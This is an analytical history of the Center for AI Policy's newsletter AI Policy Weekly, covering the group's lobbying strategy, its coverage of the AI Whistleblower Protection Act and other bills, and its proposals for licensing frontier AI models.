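# AI Policy Weekly, the newsletter of the Center for AI Policy (2023–2025)

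## The Center for AI Policy and the start of its newsletter

*AI Policy Weekly* was a free email newsletter about artificial intelligence. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, D.C., published it from December 2023 until the group ran out of money in mid-2025. Jakub Kraus, one of CAIP's first staff members, was the main author. A typical issue covered three recent stories. The greeting in *AI Policy Weekly #76*, from May 2025, describes the intended readers as "U.S. AI policy professionals", a group that includes congressional staff, lobbyists, agency officials and think-tank researchers. CAIP was separate from the similarly named Center for AI Safety.

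### The founding of CAIP

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023. That spring, hundreds of AI experts had signed public warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Congress had begun to hold hearings on the technology. CAIP's founders meant to take these warnings to policymakers and work out what a law against the danger would look like. CAIP later explained on its website that very few researchers were doing either at the time.

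The Center for AI Policy introduced itself in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The post named Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Kraus as chief operating officer. Green-Lowe later said that the group was started by four volunteers, none of whom had any political experience.

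The founders wrote that many organisations in the field were developing ideas and gathering influence for later use. CAIP planned to write legislative text and lobby for it immediately, while the attention AI received in 2023 lasted. It also planned to tell policymakers openly that the risk of human extinction was the reason for its proposals. It could have talked only about fraud, deepfakes or lost jobs, which policymakers were less likely to dismiss as science fiction.

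The founders thought that governments would probably have to "prevent unsafe AI development for multiple years" to avoid an AI catastrophe. To do this, a government would need control over the relevant computing resources, an understanding of the risks and a readiness to shut projects down, and in 2023 the US government had little of any of these. So the founders asked for the capacity to stop AI development, which they called a "stop button", and drafted a bill to create a federal authority that could use it. They did not yet ask anyone to use it. In 2025 Green-Lowe still said that CAIP did not advocate a pause, and that staffers who heard the word "ban" tended to go blank and end the meeting.

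The limited early evidence suggests that being open about extinction was not a mistake. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is an interview with another advocate, who held some 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in 2023. The advocate had half expected ridicule and found them surprisingly open-minded. But staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, as the advocate pointed out, and would not have said that a meeting was a waste of time.

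Lightspeed Grants, a grant-making programme, and private donors paid for CAIP's first months. On its website, CAIP credited its seed funding to an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. This is very likely the Lightspeed money, since Tallinn was Lightspeed's main backer. Later support came mostly from individuals whom CAIP did not name, several of whom had made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. The group refused money from any company that designs or builds AI software or hardware. It was also a 501(c)(4), an American non-profit that can lobby far more freely than an ordinary charity but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. These two choices protected CAIP's freedom to say what it liked to Congress but narrowed its pool of potential funders. The group was already described as "funding constrained" in its launch post.

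CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the founding group left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe, a Harvard-trained lawyer who had worked on product safety cases and later as a data scientist, took over as executive director. He kept drafting legislation and, until October 2024, writing every grant application. The staff did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025, by which time it included former congressional aides with a decade or more of experience on Capitol Hill. CAIP averaged the equivalent of about six full-time staff over its life, and the newsletter began when it had the fewest.

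### Why Congress

Green-Lowe argued for Congress largely by ruling out everyone else. A president can act quickly, but the next president can undo the work in a day: Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and it did not outlast his term. State legislatures can pass laws, but Congress can override them, and federal politicians can lean on a governor. Green-Lowe's example was SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after members of the state's own delegation in Washington had pressed him to. He added that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the entire Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million. (The two sums buy different things, so the comparison is more vivid than exact.)

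Green-Lowe also considered voluntary standards inadequate, because they fail if one company holds out and companies that sign up can change their minds. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, but he said it broke the promise and faced no financial penalty. He therefore looked to Congress, which has the power to overrule very rich companies and seldom repeals its own laws. However, a badly designed law would last just as long as a good one.

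Green-Lowe accepted that Congress hardly ever acts and planned around it. He thought safety advocates had wasted an opportunity in the spring of 2023, when legislators were alarmed about AI, because they had neither a finished proposal nor a political network. CAIP's job was to have both in place before the next opportunity, which might come with a mass movement or with an AI disaster small enough for normal government to survive. This strategy is sensible, but it is very hard to evaluate from outside because a group preparing for a crisis cannot show beforehand that its preparation is any good.

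His second argument was that Congress needed advocates, not just better research. He put the value of work on AI governance at roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, so is the product, however high Q is. A new engineering technique may spread by itself because engineers want to use it, but a proposed regulation has opponents with money and must compete with hundreds of other causes for the same few people's attention.

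### How a bill becomes law

Most of the newsletter's coverage of Congress was about pending bills, most of which were never going to become law.

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill and become its sponsor. Colleagues who add their names to it are its co-sponsors. Co-sponsoring requires little of them, but other offices see a long list of co-sponsors from both parties as a sign that the bill is safe to support. The bill then goes to a committee, a standing panel of members who handle one field, such as commerce or the armed forces. Most bills go no further. The committee's chair decides which ones get a hearing and a "markup", the session where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair needs no particular reason not to take up a bill.

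A bill that gets out of committee needs floor time and a majority vote. In the Senate, it usually also needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. To save time, sponsors often have an ally introduce a companion bill, with the same or nearly the same wording, in the other chamber so that both can work on it at once.

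Center for AI Policy staff covered the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in issue 76. The bill had a very strong start, though this did not guarantee it a vote. Its sponsor was Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and two other Republicans and three Democrats co-sponsored it. In the House, a Republican and a Democrat, both from California, were introducing the companion bill.

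A bill must also become law before the end of the two-year Congress in which it is introduced, or its sponsor has to start over. Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each Congress, and only a few percent become law. The Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025, which covers most of the newsletter's life, was unproductive even by this standard, as wars, leadership fights, the budget and a presidential election took up much of its attention. Advocates therefore take a special interest in the few measures that Congress feels bound to pass every year, chiefly the spending bills and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, because a small AI provision that would fail on its own may pass as part of one of them.

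### Half an hour a year

Members of Congress rely on their staff to read proposals, and Green-Lowe estimated how much time a staffer has for each one. The estimate assumes that a hard-working staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology and telecoms. If that area includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if 25 AI proposals are in circulation, each gets one hour. Phone calls, breaking news and angry constituents take up half of that hour, leaving 20 or 30 minutes a year for each proposal. The staffer may well have a degree in political science and have never written code.

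A former colleague later cited the figure as 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI as a whole, which makes the problem sound about fifty times worse than Green-Lowe's own calculations do. Those calculations relied on round guesses, but the general picture matches *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, in which staffers kept telling the advocate that AI was really important and that they were busy.

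A short weekly digest suits such a reader well. Issue 76 is about 1,200 words long and takes five to six minutes to read. A year of issues that length would take about five hours, a fifth of the 25 that Green-Lowe's hypothetical staffer has for AI, and would save the staffer from having to look for the news. No one could spend that long on a single group's bill, but a reader might well spend it keeping up with the subject, and would see the group's name and opinions every week. This is an inference from the numbers, not CAIP's stated reason for starting a newsletter. Green-Lowe made his estimate about advocacy in general in 2025, when the newsletter was well over a year old. He also warned advocates not to expect politicians to download their papers, and recommended visiting in person with a good anecdote, which is harder to ignore than an email.

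Kraus knew these readers firsthand. He and Green-Lowe had met more than 50 congressional staffers by the time of *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, a conversation with the two of them from when they were still drafting a model bill.

### From *3-Shot Learning* to *AI Policy Weekly*

The newsletter began under another name. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the farewell issue, Kraus dated its start to December 2023 and quoted from the fourth issue, originally titled "3-Shot Learning #4". His only comment was "IYKYK" ("if you know, you know").

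The joke probably refers to few-shot learning, a machine-learning term for giving a language model a few worked examples in a request, followed by a new case to handle in the same way. Each example is a "shot". A three-shot translation request might contain three English words with their French equivalents, then a fourth English word for the model to translate. A capable model infers the pattern and supplies the French without being retrained for the task. Similarly, the newsletter gives its readers three stories an issue, from which they can generalise. Kraus didn't explain the joke, so this reading is a guess, but the three-story format fits it too well to leave much doubt.

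It is not known when or why the newsletter's name changed from *3-Shot Learning* to *AI Policy Weekly*. The fourth issue still used the old name, and at a weekly pace it would have appeared in early January 2024. CAIP may have wanted a name that a staffer would understand at once in a crowded inbox. The old one was a joke for people who already understood how language models work, and they were not the readers CAIP most needed to reach.

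Kraus also referred to the old fourth issue as *AI Policy Weekly* #4, so the numbering continued through the change. The *AI Policy Weekly* entry in Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, lists 78 posts, which matches 77 numbered issues and one short notice that CAIP sent after it had stopped work. The last numbered issue appeared around the end of May 2025. Seventy-six weeks earlier was the middle of December 2023, so Kraus must have missed few weeks, if any.

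### Jakub Kraus

Kraus kept up that pace alongside several other jobs. He had studied data science and mathematics at the University of Michigan. According to his Center for AI Policy staff biography, *Jakub Kraus*, he had also led the Michigan AI Safety Initiative, taught online courses on AI safety and worked as a research assistant at the Center for AI Safety.

At CAIP he moved from chief operating officer to "technical content lead", a role that covered most of the group's public material. In October 2023, two months before the newsletter began, he wrote in praise of a framework for AI legislation from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. From January 2024 he worked on briefings for congressional staff about elections, the workforce, privacy, education and finally, in March 2025, cybersecurity. He also wrote explainers, including one on how AI systems develop abilities their makers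 did not plan.

Kraus also hosted the *Center for AI Policy Podcast*, which ran for seventeen episodes. Larsen, the group's first chief executive, was the first guest. Kraus interviewed researchers, journalists and policy analysts, often for an hour or more, including Katja Grace on what thousands of AI researchers expect from the technology, Kelsey Piper on the exit documents that OpenAI had given departing employees, and Anton Korinek on AI and the labour market. Episodes came out about once a month, the last on 7 June 2025. Kraus went on to write about AI for Lawfare, a legal and security publication, and his contributor page there mentions only the newsletter and the podcast from his time at CAIP.

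## How an issue was put together and what it covered

Issue 76 opens with a two-sentence greeting in which CAIP introduces itself and promises three important developments in AI. Previews in the Reletter directory show the same greeting at the top of issues 74 and 75. Issue 76 then has three stories, each under its own headline, followed by a list called "CAIP News", a "Quote of the Week" and a sign-off from Kraus.

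CAIP News had four items that week. CAIP had held a panel on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in a House office building on 20 May. Joe Kwon had written a report on the same subject for CAIP and an article on transparency for *Tech Policy Press*. The last item, which Kraus labelled "from the archives", was a blog post from the previous September about Green-Lowe's trip to New York. The sign-off gave Kraus's email address and asked for feedback, story ideas or music recommendations. At least one reader sent him music, and wrote under the farewell issue that it was some consolation to have given him a few things to enjoy.

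### Chips for the Gulf and a week of Google products

The lead story in issue 76 was Donald Trump's mid-May trip to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The biggest announcement was a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with work already under way on the first gigawatt. Kraus explained that 5 gigawatts could power millions of NVIDIA's best AI chips, and cited the chip expert Lennart Heim, who thought the campus was bigger than any AI infrastructure announced before. Reuters had reported that the administration might let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 5 gigawatts would run 2.5 million chips, or five years of imports at the reported rate.

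The Biden administration had been reluctant to support AI projects in the UAE because of China's influence there. Its Diffusion Framework, a rule on chip exports, would have made companies meet high security standards before installing large numbers of chips in the country. The Trump administration had just repealed the rule. The Commerce Department had promised a replacement but given no timeline, according to *Government Updates*, part of a newsletter from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kraus therefore slightly overstated the case by telling readers that a replacement was "coming soon".

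Elsewhere in the story, Kraus was careful not to overstate what he knew. He wrote that a 1-gigawatt cluster OpenAI had announced for Abu Dhabi "seems to be" the one in the government's announcement, and he credited the *New York Times* with the report that a broader Saudi deal was on its way. He also gave the administration's side, reporting that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the deal had strong guarantees against diversion of the technology, and that the UAE had promised to fund American data centres at least as large as its own. Kraus held back from saying whether the deal was a good idea, though CAIP had opinions about chip security and, according to the farewell issue, had endorsed a bill on tracking exported chips.

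The second story covered Google's annual developer conference in 17 one-line items, from a reasoning mode that improved its Gemini 2.5 Pro model at mathematics and coding to near real-time translation between English and Spanish in video calls. Kraus warned that some of the tools were available only to a limited audience and that others would come later in the year. After the list he added AlphaEvolve, a system for writing and improving code that Google had introduced several days before the conference. Google had already used it to run its data centres more efficiently and to speed up the training of Gemini. Although it came after items such as a music generator for YouTube Shorts, AlphaEvolve was surely the most important item in the story for a group that worried about losing control of AI, because AI that helps to build better AI could leave a legislature very little time to react.

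The spring 2025 issues of *AI Policy Weekly* ranged beyond US legislation, even though CAIP existed to lobby Congress. Issue 75 led with a U.S. Copyright Office report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The Office released it one day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and one day before the administration reportedly fired the head of the Office, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). The Office wrote that training a model on a large and diverse dataset will "often be transformative", which helps developers who rely on fair use, the American legal defence for some kinds of unlicensed copying.

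Issue 74 led with the White House's "skinny budget", an outline request for 2026. CSET also covered the request, and reported that it would cut non-defence spending by 23 percent and raise defence spending by 13 percent. The request was addressed to Congress, which has to pass the actual spending bills. But of eight stories from issues 74 to 77, six of them from the last two issues, only two are mainly about bills or laws. The greeting's phrase, "developments in AI", describes these four issues better. Four consecutive issues from one spring are a small sample, though, and the balance may have been different at other times, such as the weeks before Congress passed a defence bill.

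### The whistleblower bill, in summary and in full

The third story in issue 76 was about a bill, Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Kraus summarised it in about 300 words. He did not explain why anyone thought it necessary. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release, AI companies had allegedly used severance and non-disclosure agreements that discouraged current and former employees from going to the government. The summary is mostly accurate, but it departs in several places from the text that Grassley introduced on 15 May, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). (The U.S. Congress record gives the same date for the House companion, H.R. 3460.)

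Kraus wrote that the bill would protect "workers involved in AI systems". The bill's text covers any current or former employee or independent contractor of almost any business who makes a report about AI, even if their job doesn't involve it. A bank clerk who reported that the bank's automated lending system broke federal discrimination law could claim protection, just as an engineer at OpenAI could.

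A worker can report two things. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone get hold of state-of-the-art AI. Kraus described this as a risk of theft, but the text covers "theft or other means", which would presumably include a company accidentally leaving a model on an open server. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Kraus quoted the words about danger in full. CAIP probably cared about them most, since few federal laws in 2025 dealt with catastrophic risks from AI, so a company could take such a risk without breaking any of them.

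Kraus left out that the bill protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that something is a vulnerability or a violation, so a worker who makes an honest and sensible mistake is still protected. He correctly said that workers can report to regulators, the Attorney General, Congress or the appropriate people inside the company. The bill does not mention journalists, and it would not protect an employee who went straight to a newspaper.

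Employees who suffer retaliation start by filing a complaint with the Department of Labor, a procedure the bill borrows from a law that protects airline workers. Under that law, employees must show that their whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Such borrowing is common, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long line of sector-specific whistleblower laws, including one for nuclear energy in 1978.

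If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in a federal district court and have a jury hear the case. Kraus wrote that this option depends on the delay not being "due to the whistleblower's actions". Under the text, the employee loses this option only if the delay is due to the whistleblower's bad faith. An employee who was slow to find documents could still sue.

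Kraus did not mention deadlines. The text bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation or more than three years after the employee learned the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. The airline law's deadline is more dangerous for an employee because it allows only 90 days to file the first complaint.

An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. Kraus described these as remedies for winning in court, but the bill also grants them to an employee who wins at the Labor Department without a trial. He then wrote that employers cannot force whistleblowers to give up their protections. The bill goes further and says no contract can waive them. An employee could not willingly give them up for severance pay, and a private arbitration agreement could not keep the case from the department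 or the courts.

Apart from the missing deadlines, all these mistakes make the bill look weaker than it is. CAIP supported the bill, so if Kraus had slanted his summary to help it, the mistakes would probably have made it look stronger. More likely he was just condensing several pages of legal text into a few paragraphs. The summary was good enough to help a staffer decide whether to open the bill, but an employee considering reporting a company would have needed the bill itself.

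Kraus introduced Grassley as chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee but omitted that the Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. This omission would have mattered more to the staffer, because Grassley could not schedule a markup there. The 22 organisations named in the Senate Judiciary Committee press release addressed their letter of support to Cassidy for this reason. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

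### Where the reporting turns into advocacy

Kraus mostly kept his opinions to the last lines of his stories. The story on the Gulf ends with "Chips have joined oil as the currency of Middle East relations", a journalistic flourish that commits CAIP to no position. The Google story ends by claiming that the company's announcements "show that AI progress is not slowing down". This claim was useful to CAIP because Congress could safely wait if progress were levelling off. It was correct, but a product showcase is poor evidence for it, because Google chose what to show and would have found 17 things to announce even in a slow year.

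After seven paragraphs of summary, Kraus ended the whistleblower story by reporting that the Center for AI Policy had "firmly endorsed" the bill in Grassley's press release. The center's statement there called the bill "strong and effective" and asked Congress to advance it "without delay". Sponsors collect such statements from friendly groups. Senator Coons's office (2025), for example, published one from Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said that industry employees know firsthand of practices that may endanger the public.

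To Kraus's credit, the disclosure in issue 76 tells readers that the author's employer supports the bill, but it also works as a recommendation. It doesn't mention that CAIP had been asking for a law of this sort for four months before Grassley introduced one. The Center for AI Policy's web page *CAIP work* lists whistleblower protection as one of three parts of the group's 2025 Action Plan, a set of modest proposals for Congress that it had published in January.

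Kraus could use the quote of the week to make a point in someone else's words. In issue 76 he quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had said on a podcast that people could soon wake up in "a world where there is no cybersecurity" and where bank accounts were no longer safe. Cybersecurity was another part of CAIP's Action Plan. With Republicans controlling Congress, a warning about AI from a Republican vice president was also far more useful to CAIP than another one from a safety group would have been.

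All of this is mild compared with what CAIP published elsewhere. In October 2024 it ran an opinion piece on its website called "Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power". The newsletter's farewell issue, by contrast, closes by quoting the blog of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully." Kraus read the line as support for CAIP's belief that the most powerful AI companies need better incentives to avoid catastrophe. A staffer from an office friendly to the technology industry could have read either of the last two issues without taking offence, and Kraus may well have written them with such readers in mind.

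### The farewell issue's case for preparation

Issue 77 came out as CAIP was closing. Instead of the week's news, Kraus covered three trends from the newsletter's lifetime: AI capabilities, the hardware behind them, and Congress's response. The sections on capabilities and hardware together support the argument in the section on Congress.

The argument starts with a list of 32 things that AI could already do, most of which had become possible within the previous three years. Some are serious, like predicting how proteins, DNA and small molecules fit together or solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a silver medalist. Others are playful, like preserving Darth Vader's voice or designing a game that combines Tetris and Bejeweled. The last two entries, on generating video with sound and translating speech during a call, repeat items from the Google story in issue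 76, the first word for word. The list is also roughly chronological, and Kraus seems to have compiled it from the highlights of his old issues. If so, the newsletter regularly covered new AI abilities well before its last month.

Kraus carefully qualified some items on the list, describing the AI research that a system could do by itself as "simplistic" and noting that the system that matched family doctors consulted with patients by text chat. But the list has no success rates, so a reader cannot tell which of these things AI did reliably and which it had done once in a demonstration. A reader also cannot tell from "Play Pokémon Red" whether the model ever finished the game.

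Kraus had advised policymakers to start by understanding what AI could do and where it was heading, but the list's Olympiad entry was soon out of date. Within two months of the issue, an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, according to an edition of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter listed on My Podcast Data.

In the hardware part of the issue, Kraus explained why he expected these abilities to keep growing. In 2012, he wrote, researchers trained one of the world's best AI models on two chips, while the top models of 2025 needed tens of thousands. With more computing power, developers can train a model on more data, which improves its performance. They can also run more experiments and so discover algorithms that get more out of each chip.

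Kraus then listed 15 signs of how much money and electricity was going into hardware. Microsoft had signed a 20-year contract to revive a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that data centres would use between 6.7 and 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. The most persuasive figure is NVIDIA's quarterly revenue from data centres, because it measures what customers had actually spent. It reached $39.1 billion in the company's latest quarter, up from $3.3 billion just over three years earlier, which means it more than doubled each year on average.

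Many of the other figures were only plans. OpenAI intended to invest $500 billion in American infrastructure over four years, and the European Union hoped to "mobilize" €200 billion. The main pledges on the list total roughly $1.4 trillion, and some may overlap, so Kraus's heading, "Trillions of Dollars Will Fuel Stronger AI", slightly overstated the evidence he gave.

Kraus concluded that AI's "sci-fi capabilities will only continue to advance" as supercomputers cover the planet. The step from stronger AI to urgent preparation is the least developed part of his argument. Almost none of the 32 abilities on the list are alarming, and a reader who did not already share CAIP's fears could accept every entry, expect AI to keep improving, and conclude that Congress should not interfere. CAIP's conclusion also requires believing that more capable systems will be easier to misuse or harder to control,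 which Kraus did not argue in the parts on capabilities and hardware. The dangers come up mostly in the part on Congress, in one-line descriptions of bills on subjects such as biological threats from the misuse of AI and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

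## The newsletter's account of Congress and CAIP's own proposals

The last part of issue 77, headed "Urgent Preparations Remain Unfinished", is about Congress. Kraus listed the AI-related laws that Congress had passed since the newsletter began in December 2023, then eight bills that CAIP had endorsed but Congress had not passed.

### What Congress passed

The list of laws has seven entries. One covers the NDAAs for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which set up defence programmes such as tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated cyberattack. Another covers the 2024 spending bills, which paid for the Defense Department to adopt AI but cut the budget of the federal cybersecurity agency. The ADVANCE Act aimed to make nuclear power easier to build, and the Building Chips in America Act exempted some subsidised chip projects from environmental review. An aviation law created an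 advisory committee on autonomous flight, and another law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The most recent, the Take It Down Act, dealt with sexual images published without the subject's consent.

As Kraus describes them, none of these laws requires frontier AI developers to test their models, protect them from theft or tell the government what the models can do. The Take It Down Act comes closest to regulating a harm from AI, but it imposes duties on the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them. Two of the other laws help supply electricity and chips, and Kraus had just cited the growth of both as a reason for urgency. Congress had arguably done more to speed AI up than to make it safe, though Kraus did not say so. His list was also generous, since it included laws on nuclear power, drones and TikTok, which are only loosely related to the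 risks that worried CAIP.

### The roadmap

Kraus also wrote that the Senate's bipartisan AI working group had "published a roadmap for AI policy" and that a House task force had published 273 pages of recommendations. He did not evaluate either report.

CAIP had been much ruder about the roadmap when it came out in May 2024. In the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), a press statement from the following day, Green-Lowe complained that a year of "listening sessions" had not produced any draft legislation. He said the four senators in the group had merely urged Congress to "analyze" the risks, and that their roadmap had "no destination". He quoted one of the four, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, as saying a year earlier that the approach to AI "must be fast-moving". Green-Lowe then recommended CAIP's own model bill.

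The complaint was slightly unfair, because the senators had written the roadmap for the committees, whose job is to produce bills. But Kraus's list supports Green-Lowe's main point. A year after the roadmap, Congress still had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership*, which lists its work with dates, shows that CAIP's public statements varied more in tone than the newsletter did. In December 2024 the group commended the House task force's "landmark" report and called the 2025 NDAA "valuable yet incomplete". Two weeks later it published an opinion piece in *The Hill* saying that Congress had "dropped the ball on AI safety".

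### The eight bills CAIP endorsed

Five of the eight bills would only have given work to federal agencies. The other three would have affected companies more directly, by protecting whistleblowers, controlling chip exports and putting frontier models under federal oversight.

None of the eight bills appears to have become law by August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists only the Take It Down Act as enacted. The tracker deliberately omits some AI bills, and Congress could have included part of one of the eight in a larger law, so the tracker is better evidence about the prominent bills than about the obscure ones.

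The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (VET AI) Act would support standards for outside assessments of AI systems. Such standards matter because, if a law makes an AI company hire an auditor, someone has to decide what the auditor should test and what counts as a pass. In 2025 there was little agreement about either.

The Secure AI Act would improve the government's monitoring of AI security incidents. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a newer bill with a similar aim, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws. Reporting would be voluntary, so a company could choose not to report an embarrassing flaw.

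CAIP endorsed two bills on biosecurity. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would improve the standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Laboratories buy this DNA from specialist manufacturers, and a terrorist might use it to make a pathogen. The other bill would require the federal health department to address the risk of people using AI to create biological threats. The AI newsletter Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory, which it had still not done.

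It is unclear whether the sponsors have reintroduced all four of these bills in the current Congress.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of verifying the location of advanced AI chips before companies could export them. This would make it harder to smuggle chips to China through a third country. Of the eight bills, it may have the best chance of becoming law soon. According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, from July 2026, the Senate was reportedly going to include it in its version of the next NDAA. The House passed its own version on 22 July. Inclusion in the Senate text would greatly improve the bill's chances, but negotiators often drop provisions when they merge the two versions.

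The CREATE AI Act would establish a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, giving researchers access to computing power and data that they could not otherwise afford. Although CAIP was worried about AI progress, it had argued in April 2025 that such a federal programme could support research into explaining how AI systems reach their outputs. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026. Steptoe still listed it as "introduced" in August, so that label evidently covers bills that have cleared a committee.

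The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had the same label in both chambers, more than a year after its strong start.

The last bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, was the closest to what CAIP wanted. It would establish federal oversight of frontier models to reduce the risk that people use them for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and cover certain chips and rented computing infrastructure. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led the senators behind the bill, and CAIP applauded them on 20 December 2024.

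That Congress ended two weeks later, the bill expired with it, and Romney left the Senate. Almost five months after that, in issue 77, Kraus asked Congress to pass "these bipartisan bills without delay". Kraus did not mention that this one would need a new sponsor, so a busy staffer could easily have thought all eight were still pending.

Little had changed by 17 September 2026, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In June, however, the House had passed a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

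### From a licence to an audited permit

CAIP thought even the full list of eight was far too little. Its larger aim was a law that would let the government keep dangerous AI models off the market, and it proposed three versions of that law in two years.

In its 2023 launch post, the Center for AI Policy described a new federal authority that would license advanced AI systems and monitor the hardware they run on. Developers would face strict liability for extreme harms, so a victim could win compensation without proving the developer was careless. The authority would also keep Congress and the president informed about frontier AI and could shut down its development in a clear emergency.

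The second version was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) lists the bill's main parts as permits, hardware monitoring, liability reform, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. CAIP called the bill "sweeping" and "comprehensive" in its announcement, which the AI blogger Zvi (2024) reproduced in *RTFB*, his review of the bill.

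A year later CAIP preferred words like "commonsense" and "balanced". The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced the third version, RAIA, in a press release on 29 April 2025. RAIA would apply only to the largest general-purpose systems and would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, and narrow AI, such as a program that only reads X-rays.

A developer covered by RAIA would need a permit before deploying a frontier model. Independent auditors would first have to confirm that the model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. Data centres would have to meet minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity and verify their customers' identities. A team of government experts would track AI trends. The government could intervene in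 an emergency under set procedures, with compensation for innocent parties.

RAIA keeps all five main parts of the 2024 bill, but it looks milder than the 2023 proposal in at least two ways. Private auditors would do much of the checking, so the government would need fewer experts, who are hard to hire on federal salaries. The press release also refers to a "standard of care" for developers instead of strict liability. A standard of care usually means a company is liable only if it was less careful than it should have been, which would be a considerable concession to the industry.

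The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), the web page explaining the group's reasons, acknowledges that RAIA was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025. But CAIP considered it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The group invited congressional offices to use any part of the bill, with or without credit.

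A congressional office would also have wanted to know what all this would cost. Kraus reported in issue 77 that his colleague Claudia Wilson had just finished a "careful mathematical estimate" of the total cost to government and industry, but he didn't give the figure, which would have been one of the most useful numbers in the issue. The estimate came a month after RAIA, so CAIP had launched the bill without it and had almost no time left to use it.

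### Objections to licensing

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, criticised the 2024 licensing bill in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, under the title "The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI". He wrote that the bill would regulate benign systems such as weather forecasting models. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) called his article "deeply misleading" and said the bill explicitly exempted these systems. The letter also rejected his account of the bill's effect on open-source projects.

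RAIA's $1 billion threshold is a better answer to Chilson than the letter was. A typical weather model would be exempt both for being narrow and for being cheap to train. Universities, start-ups and most open-source developers would be exempt too. But a threshold high enough to reassure them may become too high to be safe. Developers keep finding more efficient algorithms, as Kraus noted in issue 77. If a model costs $1 billion to train one year and an equally dangerous one costs $200 million a few years later, the second model's developer would not need a permit unless someone had lowered the threshold.

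Another worry is that a permit system would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. CAIP published a research report on whether safety and American leadership conflict, and an opinion piece called "The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety". When RAIA came out, Green-Lowe said CAIP was "not trying to stop AI progress". How convincing this is depends on how long the audits take, and the press release gives no time limit. A two-week delay would hardly matter, but a developer could lose its lead during a six-month one.

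Another question is whether anyone knows how to certify that a frontier model is safe. CAIP answered in a December 2024 article on evidence-based regulation that more science was needed, but that it was not too early to start collecting reports from developers. This is a good argument for reporting but a much weaker one for permits. A regulator can collect reports without knowing what level of risk is acceptable, but it needs to know that to decide sensibly on a permit. Developers would presumably also pay their auditors, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient.

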